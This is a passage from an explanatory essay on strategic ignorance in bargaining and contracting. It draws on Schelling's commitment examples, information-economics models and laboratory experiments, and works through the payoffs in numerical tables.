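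Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, reach a similar result in a game they designed for a laboratory experiment. Two players, A and B, divide 100 units. Each demands a whole number of units, with A going first. They get what they demand if the total is no more than 100, and nothing otherwise. If B will see A's demand, A can ask for 99 or even all 100, because B can do no better than take what is left. If B has visibly committed to not seeing it, any two demands that add up to 100 form an equilibrium, and so do two demands of 100, which leave both players with nothing. Poulsen and Roos predict an equal split only because they assume that the players will settle on it as the obvious choice. On that assumption, B gains at least 49 units by refusing to look. Without it, refusing still removes A's advantage from moving first, but B has to guess what A will demand.

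Ignorance is worth more when the other side has no other source of bargaining power. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) analyses a game in which one player proposes a division of 12 euros and the other sets the smallest share she will accept. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets 2 euros and the responder gets nothing. If the proposer sees a binding minimum before he makes his offer, she can set it at 10, and he can do no better than keep 2. If he makes his offer without seeing her minimum, a high minimum cannot raise the offer and can only lead her to refuse it. In theory, a self-interested proposer facing a self-interested responder then keeps all 12, so not seeing her minimum is worth 10 euros to him. Only he can propose a division, so she has no bargaining power once her minimum cannot influence him. The unreachable house buyer, by contrast, still faces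 a seller who can hold out for 19.

### Sending without receiving

Schelling argues that when communication works better in one direction than the other, the side that cannot receive messages may have the advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't reach it and stop it from making its own.

Suppose the buyer can send a letter but cannot receive one. The seller can commit to 19 at once or wait for his letter. If he has committed to 16, she gets 1 by waiting and nothing by committing at once. If his letter shows that he is still free to bargain, she can commit to 19 then and get 4, the same as if she had committed at once. Waiting is never worse for her and is sometimes better, so she waits. The buyer can work this out, so he commits to 16 and gets 4. His inability to receive messages removes her reason to commit early, but he wins because she learns of his commitment.

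In a domestic example from Schelling's book, a husband and wife are arguing by telephone about where to meet for dinner, and she wins by announcing where she is going and hanging up. He has heard her and can't reply, so he must either go there or eat alone.

Schelling adds that a bargainer whose messages cannot get out may also have an advantage, provided he can pretend not to know this. If the seller thought a buyer knew that his letters were not arriving, she would expect him not to commit himself, because a commitment she never hears of cannot make her yield. If he seems not to know, she has to consider that he may already have signed a commitment she will never see, and this may stop her from making her own.

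In all these cases the buyer gains only if he can commit himself. If he can't, the seller gets 4 by committing and 2.5 by holding back, whether or not he can hear her. She doesn't risk a stalemate, because he will accept 19 when he eventually learns of it.

### Oaths, agents and agendas

A bargainer may also receive a message without understanding that it is a commitment. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats an offer made with the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If commitments depend on special words or ceremonies, he says, not knowing the other side's ceremonies can be an advantage. A foreign buyer who hears "19, cross my heart" may take it for an ordinary asking price and then commit himself to 16 by the customs of his own country. If the seller realises this beforehand, she knows that swearing the oath would not restrain him, and that only her own restraint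 can prevent a stalemate.

Not recognising an oath is different from being unable to take one. Schelling also considers a society where only some people believe in the oath and everyone knows who they are. The believers have the advantage there, because only they can make a binding final offer. A foreigner who doesn't recognise the seller's oath may gain from his ignorance if he has a binding custom of his own. Without one, the seller can safely commit to 19.

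Sending an agent separates the person who hears the other side from the person who could give way. A company's directors might authorise an agent to pay at most $16,000 for the house when they cannot meet again for several months. The agent may understand the seller's position perfectly, but he cannot raise the offer, and the directors, who could, are out of reach. If the seller knows this and has not already committed herself, she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A distant principal can get the same result by sending a messenger with an offer that expires before any reply could reach him. Schelling sees a similar advantage for American diplomats when the law fixes their position and Congress will clearly not reconvene in time to change it.

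The book uses this to question the usual advice to pick good negotiators and give them full authority. Schelling argues that a negotiator's power often depends on being visibly unable to make concessions. He also gives the example of a firm that hands its unpaid bills to a collection agency. The agency can contact the debtors, who can't reach the firm with pleas or threats.

Limits on what a negotiator may discuss can also protect the people he represents. In Schelling's example, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one might try to get its way by threatening to raise an unrelated tariff out of spite. If the other country's representatives have no authority even to take notice of other goods, the first country will have to save that threat for another occasion.

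He also gives a numerical example of how much a restricted agenda can be worth. Each of two projects costs 3 and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. The parties can't share a project or compensate each other. If they discuss the projects separately, A has no reason to carry out either, so B does both. If they discuss them together, B can offer to do one if A does the other, and threaten to abandon both if A refuses. A accepts, because A would pay 3 for benefits worth 4.

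| | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate negotiations | 4 | 2 |
| One negotiation over both | 1 | 5 |

A therefore loses 3 by being able to discuss both projects at once. B's threat is not automatically believable, since B would give up the net gain of 2 from doing both projects alone if it abandoned them. B has to find a way to commit to the threat. If A's representative can discuss only one project, B cannot make the offer or the threat.

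### Threats that cannot be delivered

In Schelling's book, a "threat" is a declaration that one will do something one would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. If the threat fails, carrying it out hurts the person who made it, so its only use is to change what someone else does, and it can't do that unless the other person hears it. Someone who might face a threat can therefore discourage it by being out of reach or by destroying the means of communication, even if the motive is obvious.

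Kidnapping for ransom is an extreme case, because the kidnapper gains nothing unless he can contact someone who will pay. Schelling offers, "as a perhaps impractical suggestion", a law requiring the immediate confinement of all a victim's interested friends and relatives. Kidnappers with no one to send their demands to might give up the crime as unprofitable. But the law would protect only people not yet kidnapped, and it could make things worse for someone already in captivity by leaving the kidnapper with nobody to bargain with.

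Schelling points out in his book that in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, a threat becomes possible only when someone arrives to hear it. Angelo, governing in the Duke's absence, holds a prisoner he means to execute but has no reason to torture. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for him, Angelo proposes a dishonourable bargain, and when she refuses, he threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. Torturing the prisoner would still do Angelo no good in itself, but he can now gain by threatening it, so the sister would have been safer if he had never known who she was.

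Not sharing a language can have the same effect. Schelling describes twenty men held up by a robber who has a gun and six bullets. They could overpower him if they were willing to lose six men, so a credible threat to do so might make him give up his gun. But if he doesn't understand their language, they cannot disarm him by talking.

Many threats also depend on the person making them finding out whether the target obeyed. The secret ballot prevents this when secrecy is compulsory, because voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to. Any punishment would be unrelated to the vote they actually cast, so a person who threatens a voter gains nothing, even if the voter hears the threat.

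### What the other side knows, and when

Being unable to hear helps only if the other side knows about it. If the seller wrongly believes that her letter will arrive, she will commit to 19 and expect the buyer to yield. The buyer, who has heard nothing, may commit to 16, and both will get nothing. In his book, Schelling includes this condition in his general claim that "genuine ignorance can be an advantage to a player" if the opponent recognises it and takes it into account. He adds that this has no counterpart in zero-sum games.

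In Poulsen and Roos's game, the benefit of not looking disappears if A can't tell whether B has chosen to look. A then makes the same demand whether or not B looks, so B should look and fit its own demand to A's.

Schelling draws advice from this for soldiers sent to control a riot. Outsiders have an advantage over the local police because the crowd has fewer ways to intimidate them. But if a rioter makes a threat he thinks the soldiers have understood, and they don't give way, he may feel obliged to carry it out. So the soldiers should show that no messages are getting through. They should avoid meeting anyone's eye, ignore jeers, and behave as if they cannot tell one rioter from another.

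The ignorance must also come before the other side commits itself. Schelling remarks that being out of town when a messenger brings a threat is no use if the sender is already committed to it. In the house sale, once the seller has committed to 19, the buyer can get only 1 by yielding or nothing by committing to 16, whether or not he opens her letter. Reading it can no longer affect what she does, and it might stop him from mistakenly committing to 16. Good's theorem applies again, because her decision is already settled, like the result of a race. Schelling similarly says that the recipient of a letter that has already arrived can't rationally leave it unopened, since the sender will have assumed that he would read it and acted accordingly.

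Another defence that depends on timing is to act before anyone can make a threat. Schelling mentions police officers who carry numbered traffic tickets that they cannot erase. An officer who writes down the car's licence number before speaking to the driver can safely listen to any threat, because it is too late to cancel the ticket.

Avoiding a message can help both sides, as when a driver at a busy junction doesn't look at a policeman's signal. If the driver visibly sees the signal and ignores it, the policeman has a reason and a duty to give him a ticket. If he avoids looking and takes a right of way that isn't his, the policeman may just think him stupid and let it pass. Schelling notes that the policeman would be better off not having seen a driver who plainly understood the signal and disobeyed it, because seeing him forces the policeman to leave urgent work to protect the force's reputation.

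### When both sides commit

A bargainer who can't be reached risks a stalemate, because the other side may already have committed or may commit anyway. The risk depends partly on how unreachable he is. Schelling observes that communication is often possible but not completely reliable, and that this makes it more likely that both sides will commit.

Suppose now that the seller in the house sale can reach the buyer's agent only through an unreliable channel. She knows he has fixed orders to commit to 16 unless he first hears that she has committed to 19, in which case he must yield. If she doesn't commit, the price will be 16 and she will get 1. If she commits, she will get 4 if her message arrives in time and nothing if it doesn't.

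| Chance that her message arrives in time | Her expected payoff from committing | What she does | Buyer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Holds back | 4 |
| 20% | 0.8 | Holds back | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | Commits | 0.5 |
| 100% | 4 | Commits | 1 |

The seller commits if she thinks her chance of reaching the buyer is above 25%. A buyer she can reach half the time does worse than one she can always reach, because she still commits but half of her attempts end with no sale. If the true chance is 20% but she thinks it is 50%, she commits, and the buyer's expected payoff is 0.2 instead of the 4 it would be if she knew the true chance.

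Whether a stalemate lasts depends on how much a party loses by backing down. In later theoretical work that Chlaß and Miettinen summarise, the parties reach an efficient outcome if backing down is a deliberate choice and everyone knows how much each party would lose by it. Commitments then typically affect only how the parties divide the gains. Delay or deadlock becomes a risk when parties commit without knowing each other's moves, it is uncertain whether their commitments will hold, and backing down is impossible or would bring a significant loss.

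If the buyer and seller have both committed, the buyer could still gain $1,000 by paying $19,000, minus the penalty for breaking his commitment. With a penalty of $500, he would back down and keep $500. But a penalty that small would not have convinced the seller that he would refuse to pay $19,000. A convincing penalty has to exceed $1,000, and then he would rather lose the house than back down. With the $5,000 bet, backing down would leave him $4,000 worse off than having no sale.

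Schelling points out that after a stalemate both sides would benefit from undoing their commitments, but they may be unable to cooperate because different ways of undoing them lead to different outcomes. In the house sale, the price will be 19 if only the buyer is released from his commitment and 16 if only the seller is. They would have to negotiate over who is released, and the seller cannot negotiate with a buyer who is still out of reach.

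## Can a player be believed when it says it has not looked?

Schelling's unreachable bargainer gains only if the other side knows he is out of reach. It is easy to see that a telephone line has been cut but harder to tell whether someone has read a file, and a person who claims not to have read it often has a good reason to read it.

In Osborne's venture, Row joins if he thinks Column doesn't know which swindle works. Suppose she can find out for free and he cannot tell whether she has. She is better off knowing which swindle works whether or not he joins, so she looks. Row can predict this, so he doesn't join. Column may tell him that she hasn't looked, but she would say the same if she had, so he has no reason to believe her.

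| | Column | Row | Column's payoff | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row can see whether she looks | Doesn't look | Joins | 2 | 2 |
| Row can't see whether she looks | Looks | Stays out | 0.3 | 1 |

Taneva and Wiseman (2025, *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*) make the general point that if the others cannot observe a player's choice to look, that choice cannot influence what they do. Looking is then never worse than not looking. Good's theorem therefore applies to secret observation, which is why a bare claim of ignorance is hard to believe.

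Being able to show documents doesn't make a player's claim of ignorance credible. *Contracting Under Adverse Selection* (Schmitz, 2020) covers buyers who can prove what they know, for example by showing the seller a market study. Such a buyer can't invent a study, but he can hide one he has, so he can claim to be uninformed whether or not he is.

### A buyer who might not know

A player can sometimes gain if others merely think it may be uninformed. In *The Value of Ignorance*, Kessler (1998) studied an agent who can gather private information before another party (the principal) offers a contract. When there are two possible states of the world, the agent benefits from the possibility of remaining ignorant. Kessler found no equilibrium in which the agent is perfectly informed, even if additional information is free.

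For example, a drug company may buy an invention that will be worth either 10 or 4 to it, with equal probability. The seller names a price, knowing how likely the company is to have learned the value but not whether it has.

If the company certainly knows the value, the seller charges 10 and sells half the time, for an average of 5. If the company certainly doesn't know, the seller charges the average value, 7. The company gains nothing in either case. If there is an 80% chance that the company knows, a price of 10 would bring in only 4 on average, because an uninformed company would refuse to pay it. A price of 7 would bring in 4.2, because the company would refuse only if it knew the invention was worth 4. The seller therefore charges 7, and the company gains 3 whenever it knows the invention is worth 10.

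| Chance that the company knows the value | Price | Company's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 50% | 7 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 80% | 7 | 1.20 | 4.20 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The company does best when the chance is about 82%, just before the seller would switch to a price of 10. It profits from what it knows, while the seller keeps the price down in case the company knows nothing.

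The company needs to fix that chance in a way the seller can see. If it can look secretly and for free, it will look whenever it expects a price of 7, since looking is then worth 1.5 on average. The seller will expect this and charge 10.

A small cost of looking can make some ignorance believable. If looking costs 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which the company looks about 82% of the time and the seller charges 7 one time in five and 10 otherwise. The company's profits from looking then just cover the cost. Crémer, Khalil and Rochet, in *Strategic Information Gathering Before a Contract is Offered*, likewise find that the agent typically randomises whether to acquire information, so the principal can't be sure whether the agent is informed.

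The other party can also remove the temptation to look. *Gathering Information before Signing a Contract* (Crémer and Khalil, 1992) shows that when an agent can look, at a cost, after seeing the offer, the principal offers a contract that gives the agent no incentive to do so. Suppose looking costs the drug company 0.5. If it buys blindly at a price of 5, it gains 2 on average. Looking first would also gain it 2 on average (2.5 minus the cost), so it has no reason to look. The seller gets 5 for certain, which is more than the 4.5 it could get from a company that looks first. If looking were free, the seller would have to cut the price to 4 to remove the temptation, but it would do better to charge 10.

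Asking for evidence can hurt a buyer who really is uninformed. Suppose now that the invention has only a 20% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 4, and that there is a 90% chance the company knows its value. If the company can't prove what it knows, the seller charges 4 and always sells. If it can, the seller raises its average revenue from 4 to 4.68 by charging 10 and lowering the price to 4 when the company proves that the invention is worth only 4. A company that hasn't looked would pay up to 5.2, but it can't prove anything and won't pay 10, so it doesn't buy. Schmitz finds that the two parties' total gain can be lower when private information is provable, and here it falls from 5.2 to 4.68.

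### A manufacturer that prefers not to know

The party making the offer can gain from ignorance too. Bedard (2017), in *The strategically ignorant principal*, proves that under some conditions a principal strictly prefers not to be fully informed, whichever equilibrium follows. This holds even when she can make any kind of offer, including a menu of contracts from which she picks one after the agent has accepted the menu.

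Bedard's thesis, *Essays on Mechanism Design and the Informed Principal Problem* (2013), gives the example of a manufacturer selling cars to a dealer. The manufacturer can find out for free whether paint will stick properly under a new production process. If it does, a car costs 2.9 to make, and the dealer can resell y cars at 9 − y each. If it doesn't, a car costs 4, the only available colour is black, and the resale price is 8 − y.

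A manufacturer who knows that the paint sticks would like to sell 3.05 cars for 18.15, a profit of 9.30. (Quantities need not be whole numbers.) But a manufacturer with bad paint could propose the same deal and make 5.95, compared with only 4 from selling honestly, so the dealer has reason to doubt the offer. To be sure of being believed, the manufacturer with good paint has to sell 4 cars for 20, which reduces the profit to 8.40. A manufacturer with bad paint would make only 4 from that deal and so has no reason to propose it.

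A manufacturer who visibly hasn't checked the paint has nothing to misreport and can make one offer based on the average costs and resale prices. This avoids the distortion but also means giving up the chance to fit the quantity to the state. The table compares this with the informed manufacturer's highest equilibrium payoff, worked out from Bedard's formulas:

| Chance that the paint is bad | Best average profit if informed | Average profit if visibly uninformed |
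|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.64 | 6.38 |
| 70% | 5.32 | 5.36 |
| 90% | 4.44 | 4.43 |

Ignorance is better only when the chance of bad paint is between about 62% and 82%, and at 70% it adds less than 1% to profits. Below that range, the informed manufacturer can reduce the distortion with a menu under which the dealer loses money if the paint is bad and makes up the loss if it is good. Above it, good paint is so unlikely that avoiding the distortion matters little.

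All this assumes that the dealer can see whether the manufacturer has checked. Bedard shows that if he can't, there is always an equilibrium in which she checks. There can also be equilibria in which she sometimes stays ignorant, but the ones Bedard constructs give her the same expected profit as always checking.

### A buyer facing a monopolist

Ignorance can be worth much more to a buyer when the seller sets the price. In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) ask how much such a buyer should learn about an object's value if learning is free and the seller knows how accurate the buyer's information is but not what she has learned.

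In the example, the object is worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer, with all values equally likely. If she learns nothing, the seller charges 0.5, her average value, and she gains nothing on average. If she learns her exact value, she buys at price p with probability 1 − p. The seller's average revenue is then p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, so the price is the same. She buys half the time, and her average gain is 0.125.

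Learning less can lower the price a buyer faces. Suppose she learns only whether her value is above or below 0.62. The object is worth 0.31 to her on average if it is below, and 0.81 if it is above. If the seller charges 0.81, he sells 38% of the time and earns about 0.308 on average. If he charges 0.31, he always sells and earns 0.31. He therefore charges 0.31, and she gains 0.19 on average.

Roesler and Szentes find the best signal for the buyer. It gives her estimates of her value that range from about 0.20 to 0.87, spread so that her chance of accepting any price p in that range is about 0.20/p. All these prices therefore earn the seller the same expected revenue. In the equilibrium that is best for the buyer, the seller charges the lowest of them, and she always buys.

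| What the buyer learns | Price | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Her exact value | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Whether it is above 0.62 | 0.31 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| The best signal for her | 0.20 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

At a price of 0.20, she buys regardless of what the signal shows, sometimes paying more than the object is worth to her. The information never changes her decision in equilibrium, so she benefits from it only because it leads the seller to charge less.

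This gives her a reason to cheat. If the price is going to be 0.20, secretly learning her exact value would raise her average gain from 0.30 to about 0.32, because she could decline to buy when the object is worth less than the price. But if the seller expected her to learn her value, he would charge 0.50 and her average gain would fall to 0.125.

*Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) analyses the case in which the seller can't see how much the buyer has chosen to learn. When learning is free, there are several equilibria, which the buyer and seller rank in the same order. In the best, the buyer learns her exact value and the price is 0.50. In the worst, the price is about 0.715, the seller earns about 0.20, and the buyer's average gain is slightly above 0.04.

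The buyer's signal in this worst equilibrium is the same one that gave her 0.30 when the seller could see it. In that case, he could charge the lowest of several equally profitable prices. When he can't see the signal, the price also has to leave her with no reason to learn more. A price of 0.20 would give her a reason, but 0.715 doesn't because she already knows from the signal whether her value is above or below that price, which is all she needs to decide whether to buy.

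Her ignorance in this equilibrium is not strategic. She and the seller would both do better if she learned everything and he charged 0.50, but if he is going to charge 0.715, further learning gains her nothing. Ravid and colleagues prove that when learning has a cost, the equilibria approach the worst of those with free learning as that cost shrinks to zero. They conclude that already having information may be much better than having cheap access to it. For example, experienced traders may get better terms than novices who could easily look up the same facts.

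### Refusing a report

In these examples the players choose what to learn. Economists also study "information design", in which a designer decides what to tell the players to influence what they do. The standard model assumes the players see whatever signal the designer sends. Taneva and Wiseman add an earlier stage in which each player publicly and irrevocably chooses to look at their signal or ignore it.

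This adds what Taneva and Wiseman call a Look constraint. A player will look only if they expect at least as high a payoff from looking as from publicly refusing, given how the others would respond to the refusal. Taneva and Wiseman compare this to the requirement that a contract be good enough for people to sign.

They illustrate it with a government agency that is buying internet connectivity but doesn't know which of two solutions, E or F, it needs. It can publish a report on its operations that would let bidders work this out. A small company can invest in providing E or F cheaply, or it can make no investment and bid high. A large company bids high or low. The two solutions are equally likely to be the right one, and these are the payoffs when it is E, with the small company's first:

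| | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Small company invests in E | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Small company doesn't invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Small company invests in F | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

When the right solution is F, the payoffs from investing in E and F are swapped.

If both companies read the report, the small one invests in the right solution whatever the large one does. The large one responds by bidding low, and each gets 1, which is the outcome the agency wants. If the small company visibly hasn't read the report, investing blindly gives it an average of 1.5 against a high bid and −0.5 against a low one. Not investing gives it 2 and 0 respectively, so it doesn't invest. The large company then bids high, and each gets 2. The Look constraint fails because the small company gets 1 by looking and 2 by refusing to look.

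The small company would get 3 if it could read the report while the large one thought it hadn't, so merely saying that it hasn't read the report won't work. Taneva and Wiseman suggest that the small company could prepare and submit its bid before the agency releases the report, or immediately afterwards.

The possibility of refusal reverses two standard results about information design. One is that a designer can't do worse by holding back information until a player needs it. In Taneva and Wiseman's counterexample, the designer wants player 1 to look, and player 2 must know the state to punish player 1 for refusing. If the designer sends player 2 the state at the start, player 2 is willing to look because he expects player 1 to look too, which would make punishment unnecessary. If the designer waits until player 1 has refused, player 2 would get 0.5 by looking and 1.5 by refusing, so he refuses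 too. Player 1 can then refuse without being punished and gets 1.5 instead of 1, while the designer's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

The second counterexample is to the other standard result, that a designer can't benefit when players pass information to each other, since she could have told them everything herself. If she offers to tell both players the state, player 1 publicly refuses, because he gets 3 by refusing while player 2 is informed and only 2 by looking. She can instead offer the state only to player 1 and let him tell player 2. If player 1 refuses, neither of them knows the state, player 2 takes a safe action, and player 1 gets 0. If he looks but doesn't tell player 2, he gets 1. He does best by looking and telling player 2, which gives him 2.

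Being able to refuse information doesn't always help the players. Taneva and Wiseman construct a game in which the designer wants to maximise the players' total payoff. Each player gains by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and end up worse off than if both had looked, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Ways to show that one hasn't looked

A player's ignorance is convincing only if it lasts until the player has made its own choice. If Column opens a sealed file only after Row has irrevocably joined the venture, she can still use it to pick the right swindle. A company that bids early avoids this problem because it has already acted when the information arrives. A deadline before the release of a report has the same effect, and everyone can check the dates.

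A public record of who received the information can also help. Taneva and Wiseman give the example of an online meeting in which everyone invited can see who joined. Others can then see when someone refuses the information by staying away, although that person might still ask a colleague what was said.

Seals and access logs have a similar weakness, since they can show only that nobody has opened a particular copy. A player can give up access to the file by handing it to an intermediary, who releases it after the player has acted. The other side then has to trust the intermediary not to pass on the contents early.

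Such a safeguard need not be perfect. Suppose an access log records a secret look by Column with probability d, and Row sees the log before he chooses. If he joins whenever the log is clean, looking gives her an average of 3(1 − d) + 0.3d, while not looking gives her 2. She is better off not looking if d is above about 0.37, so a log that misses more than half of all secret looks can still make her ignorance believable.

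A log that can miss a look doesn't guarantee that Row will believe she hasn't looked. If he expects her to look, he will take a clean log to mean that she wasn't caught, and he will stay out. She then gains by looking, since 0.3 is more than 0.2, so his suspicion is justified. Only a log that catches every look rules out this equilibrium. Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, similarly find that parties who secretly gather information before designing a contract tend to gather as much as others expect of them.

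A player can instead give up the ability to use the information. Bedard (2013), in a draft of *The Strategically Ignorant Principal*, compares two kinds of term-life insurance. One requires the customer to requalify at renewal, when the insurer can use what it has privately learned about the customer's risks. The other guarantees renewal, so the insurer can't use that information to decide whether to renew. Bedard likens offering the guarantee to choosing to be strategically ignorant. The customer doesn't need to know what the insurer has learned, because the contract limits how the insurer can use it.

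Whether others can verify information gathering also matters to regulators. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, study markets in which traders may gather too much or too little private information. They show that, in general, no policy based only on prices and the amounts people trade can make both information gathering and trading efficient. A policy can achieve both if regulators can verify how much information traders acquire.

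## Do people use ignorance strategically, and does it pay?

In a laboratory, players do not have to prove their ignorance, because the experimenters control what each player sees and can truthfully tell the others who has looked. Experiments can therefore test whether visible ignorance changes how others respond, and whether people choose it when they can.

### A proposer who does not know

Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested Schelling's claim that ignorance can strengthen a bargainer on 592 participants in Cologne, most of them students. Each played once, by computer, with an anonymous partner. A proposer offered either option A or option B, and a responder accepted the offer or rejected it, which left both with nothing. Chance had already picked one of two equally likely cases. These are the payoffs in euros, with the proposer's first:

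| | Conflict case | Aligned case |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6, 1 | 6, 5 |
| Option B | 4, 5 | 4, 1 |

The proposer always prefers A. The responder also prefers A in the aligned case, but gets only 1 euro from it in the conflict case. The responder always knows which case applies.

If both players cared only about money, it wouldn't matter what the proposer knew. A responder would take 1 euro over nothing, so the proposer would always offer A and get 6. Ignorance can help here only because some people will give up money to punish an offer they resent. The proposer gains by escaping blame, whereas the seller in the house sale holds back because nothing she does can influence the buyer.

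In the first two versions of the game, the experimenters decided whether the proposer knew the case. In the conflict case, 11 of the 16 responders were willing to accept A when the proposer knew the case, compared with 15 of 16 when the proposer did not. Proposers earned €5.19 on average if they knew the case and €5.69 if they did not. The difference in acceptance is four people, and chance alone would produce one that large about 8% of the time. The statistical evidence for the difference in earnings is stronger.

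### Choosing not to know

In three further versions, the proposer could press a button to reveal the responder's payoffs or decline to, at no cost either way. In one of these versions, the responder saw whether the proposer had looked. Of the proposers, 24% declined to look. Conrads and Irlenbusch had expected nearly everyone to look, since an offer made blindly might turn out to be unfair. They had also expected responders to resent a bad offer made after declining to look as much as one made knowingly.

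In another version, the reveal button worked only half the time. The responder learned whether the proposer knew the case, but couldn't tell whether a proposer who didn't know had tried to find out. Here too, 24% of proposers declined to look. In the last version, the responder learned nothing about what the proposer knew.

These are the results in the conflict case:

| What the responder knew about the proposer | Proposers who offered A | Responders willing to accept A |
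|---|---|---|
| Experimenters revealed the case | 9 of 16 (56%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Experimenters withheld the case | 15 of 16 (94%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Chose to look | 3 of 35 (9%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Chose not to look | 12 of 12 (100%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Tried to look and succeeded | 3 of 20 (15%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Did not know, for an unclear reason | 28 of 31 (90%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| Nothing | 5 of 16 (31%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |

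Responders almost always forgave a proposer who had no way of knowing. They were less forgiving when they could see that the proposer had chosen not to know. Their forgiveness fell in between when the button was unreliable, which gave the proposer a possible excuse. The pattern is plausible, but the groups are small. The difference between 58% and 68% is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference between 40% and 58% when the button always worked.

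Better evidence comes from asking the same people about both situations. Of the 35 responders in the conflict case whose proposer had chosen to look, 14 accepted A, but 21 said they would have accepted it from a proposer who hadn't looked. One explained that "then chance would have decided". So even deliberate ignorance seems to make some responders more willing to accept A, at least when they answer hypothetically.

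Responders also judged a selfish offer more harshly when the proposer had chosen to find out whom it would hurt. They accepted A from only 40% of these proposers, compared with 69% when the experimenters had simply revealed the case.

### Did declining to look pay?

When the button was unreliable, proposers who didn't know the case earned €5.20 on average, and those who did earned €4.83. The published article, *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (2013), lists among its main findings that strategic ignorance pays if opponents are uncertain about one's intentions. But the uninformed group included many who had tried to look and failed, and the averages also depend on who was paired with whom by chance.

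Every responder said in advance whether they would accept A and whether they would accept B, which makes a fairer comparison possible. We can use these answers to calculate what a proposer following a fixed plan would have earned on average against all the responders. A proposer who knows the case can make the more profitable offer in each, while one who doesn't know does best to offer A every time.

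| | Best plan if informed | Offering A without knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters decide who knows | €5.06 | €5.81 |
| Proposer decides, and the responder sees the choice | €5.00 | €4.75 |
| Proposer decides, but the button often fails | €4.86 | €4.94 |

Ignorance gained the proposer 75 cents when the experimenters imposed it, but lost 25 cents when the proposer visibly chose it. With an unreliable button, it gained 8 cents, which is too little to support a strong conclusion. The results differ because of how often responders accepted A in the conflict case. An informed proposer in that case can offer B, which responders always accepted and which pays the proposer 4. An uninformed proposer offering A gets 6 or nothing, so ignorance earns more only if responders accept A more than two-thirds of the time in that case. They did so 94% of the time when the proposer had no choice, 58% when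 the proposer plainly chose ignorance, and 68% when they couldn't be sure whether the proposer had chosen it.

The proposers who declined to look overestimated the benefit of not looking. In the version with a reliable button, 19 of these 23 proposers thought a responder in the conflict case would accept A from someone who hadn't looked, and only 10 thought a responder would accept it from someone who had. The 72 who looked tended to believe the opposite, with 40 expecting the responder to accept A from an informed proposer and only 26 from an ignorant one. Those who looked were also more generous. Only 3 of the 35 in the conflict case offered A, while 12 of the 23 who hadn't looked said they would have offered it even if they had known.

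Some people may prefer not to know for their own peace of mind, whatever the responder thinks. Conrads and Irlenbusch took the reveal button from an earlier experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, in which one person divided money and the other had no say. Many dividers chose not to learn whether their choice would hurt the other person, then took the selfish option. In Conrads and Irlenbusch's experiment in Cologne, only 4 of 32 proposers declined to look when the responder would never find out. This suggests that many who declined in the other versions did so with the responder in mind, though 32 people are too few to measure how many.

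### Ignorant of what?

Older negotiation experiments, reviewed by Conrads and Irlenbusch, give mixed results on whether an uninformed bargainer does better. In 1960 Siegel and Fouraker had buyers and sellers agree on a price and quantity when the buyer knew both sides' payoffs and the seller knew only his own. The sellers tended to do better, although the difference was not significant. Siegel and Fouraker thought that a seller who didn't know what was realistic aimed higher and conceded less. Hamner and Harnett found a similar effect in 1975. But Roth and Murnighan found in 1982 that informed negotiators exploited uninformed ones by making lower offers when they knew the other side couldn't tell how much there was to divide.

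These results are compatible if the effect of ignorance depends on what the bargainer doesn't know. The seller and the Cologne proposer knew exactly what each deal was worth to themselves and were ignorant only of the other side's payoff. That made it hard to shame or argue them out of a demand. But someone who doesn't know the total can't recognise an unfairly low offer, and so can't credibly refuse one.

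A bargainer can also lose just by being able to look. In an experiment by Poulsen and Tan, responders set the smallest share they would accept, and proposers could look at it for free before making an offer. Proposers who looked offered exactly the minimum, but responders set higher minimums than in a version where proposers could not look. A third of the proposers who could look chose not to, and they offered half.

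### Learning not to look

Poulsen and Roos ran the demand game described earlier, in which A and B divide 100 points and B first decides whether to see A's demand. Their 254 participants in Copenhagen each played one of several versions for 15 rounds, keeping the same role but meeting randomly chosen partners. When A could see B's decision, fewer than 40% of B players refused to look in the first round, but more than 85% refused by the end. When A couldn't see the decision, an average of only 18% refused.

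The average demands and earnings show why the players learned to refuse:

| | A's demand | B's demand | A's earnings | B's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sees that B isn't looking | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| A sees that B is looking | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| B secretly doesn't look | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| B secretly looks | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Visible refusal raised B's earnings by about 15 points, but secret refusal lowered them by 12. The gain from visible refusal was well below the predicted 49 or more, because real A players didn't demand nearly everything when they knew that B was looking. Large demands were risky. In a version where B always saw A's demand, about 22% of B players responded to a demand of 65 by asking for more than the remaining 35, which left both players with nothing. When A demanded 80, 70% of B players asked for more than the remaining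 20.

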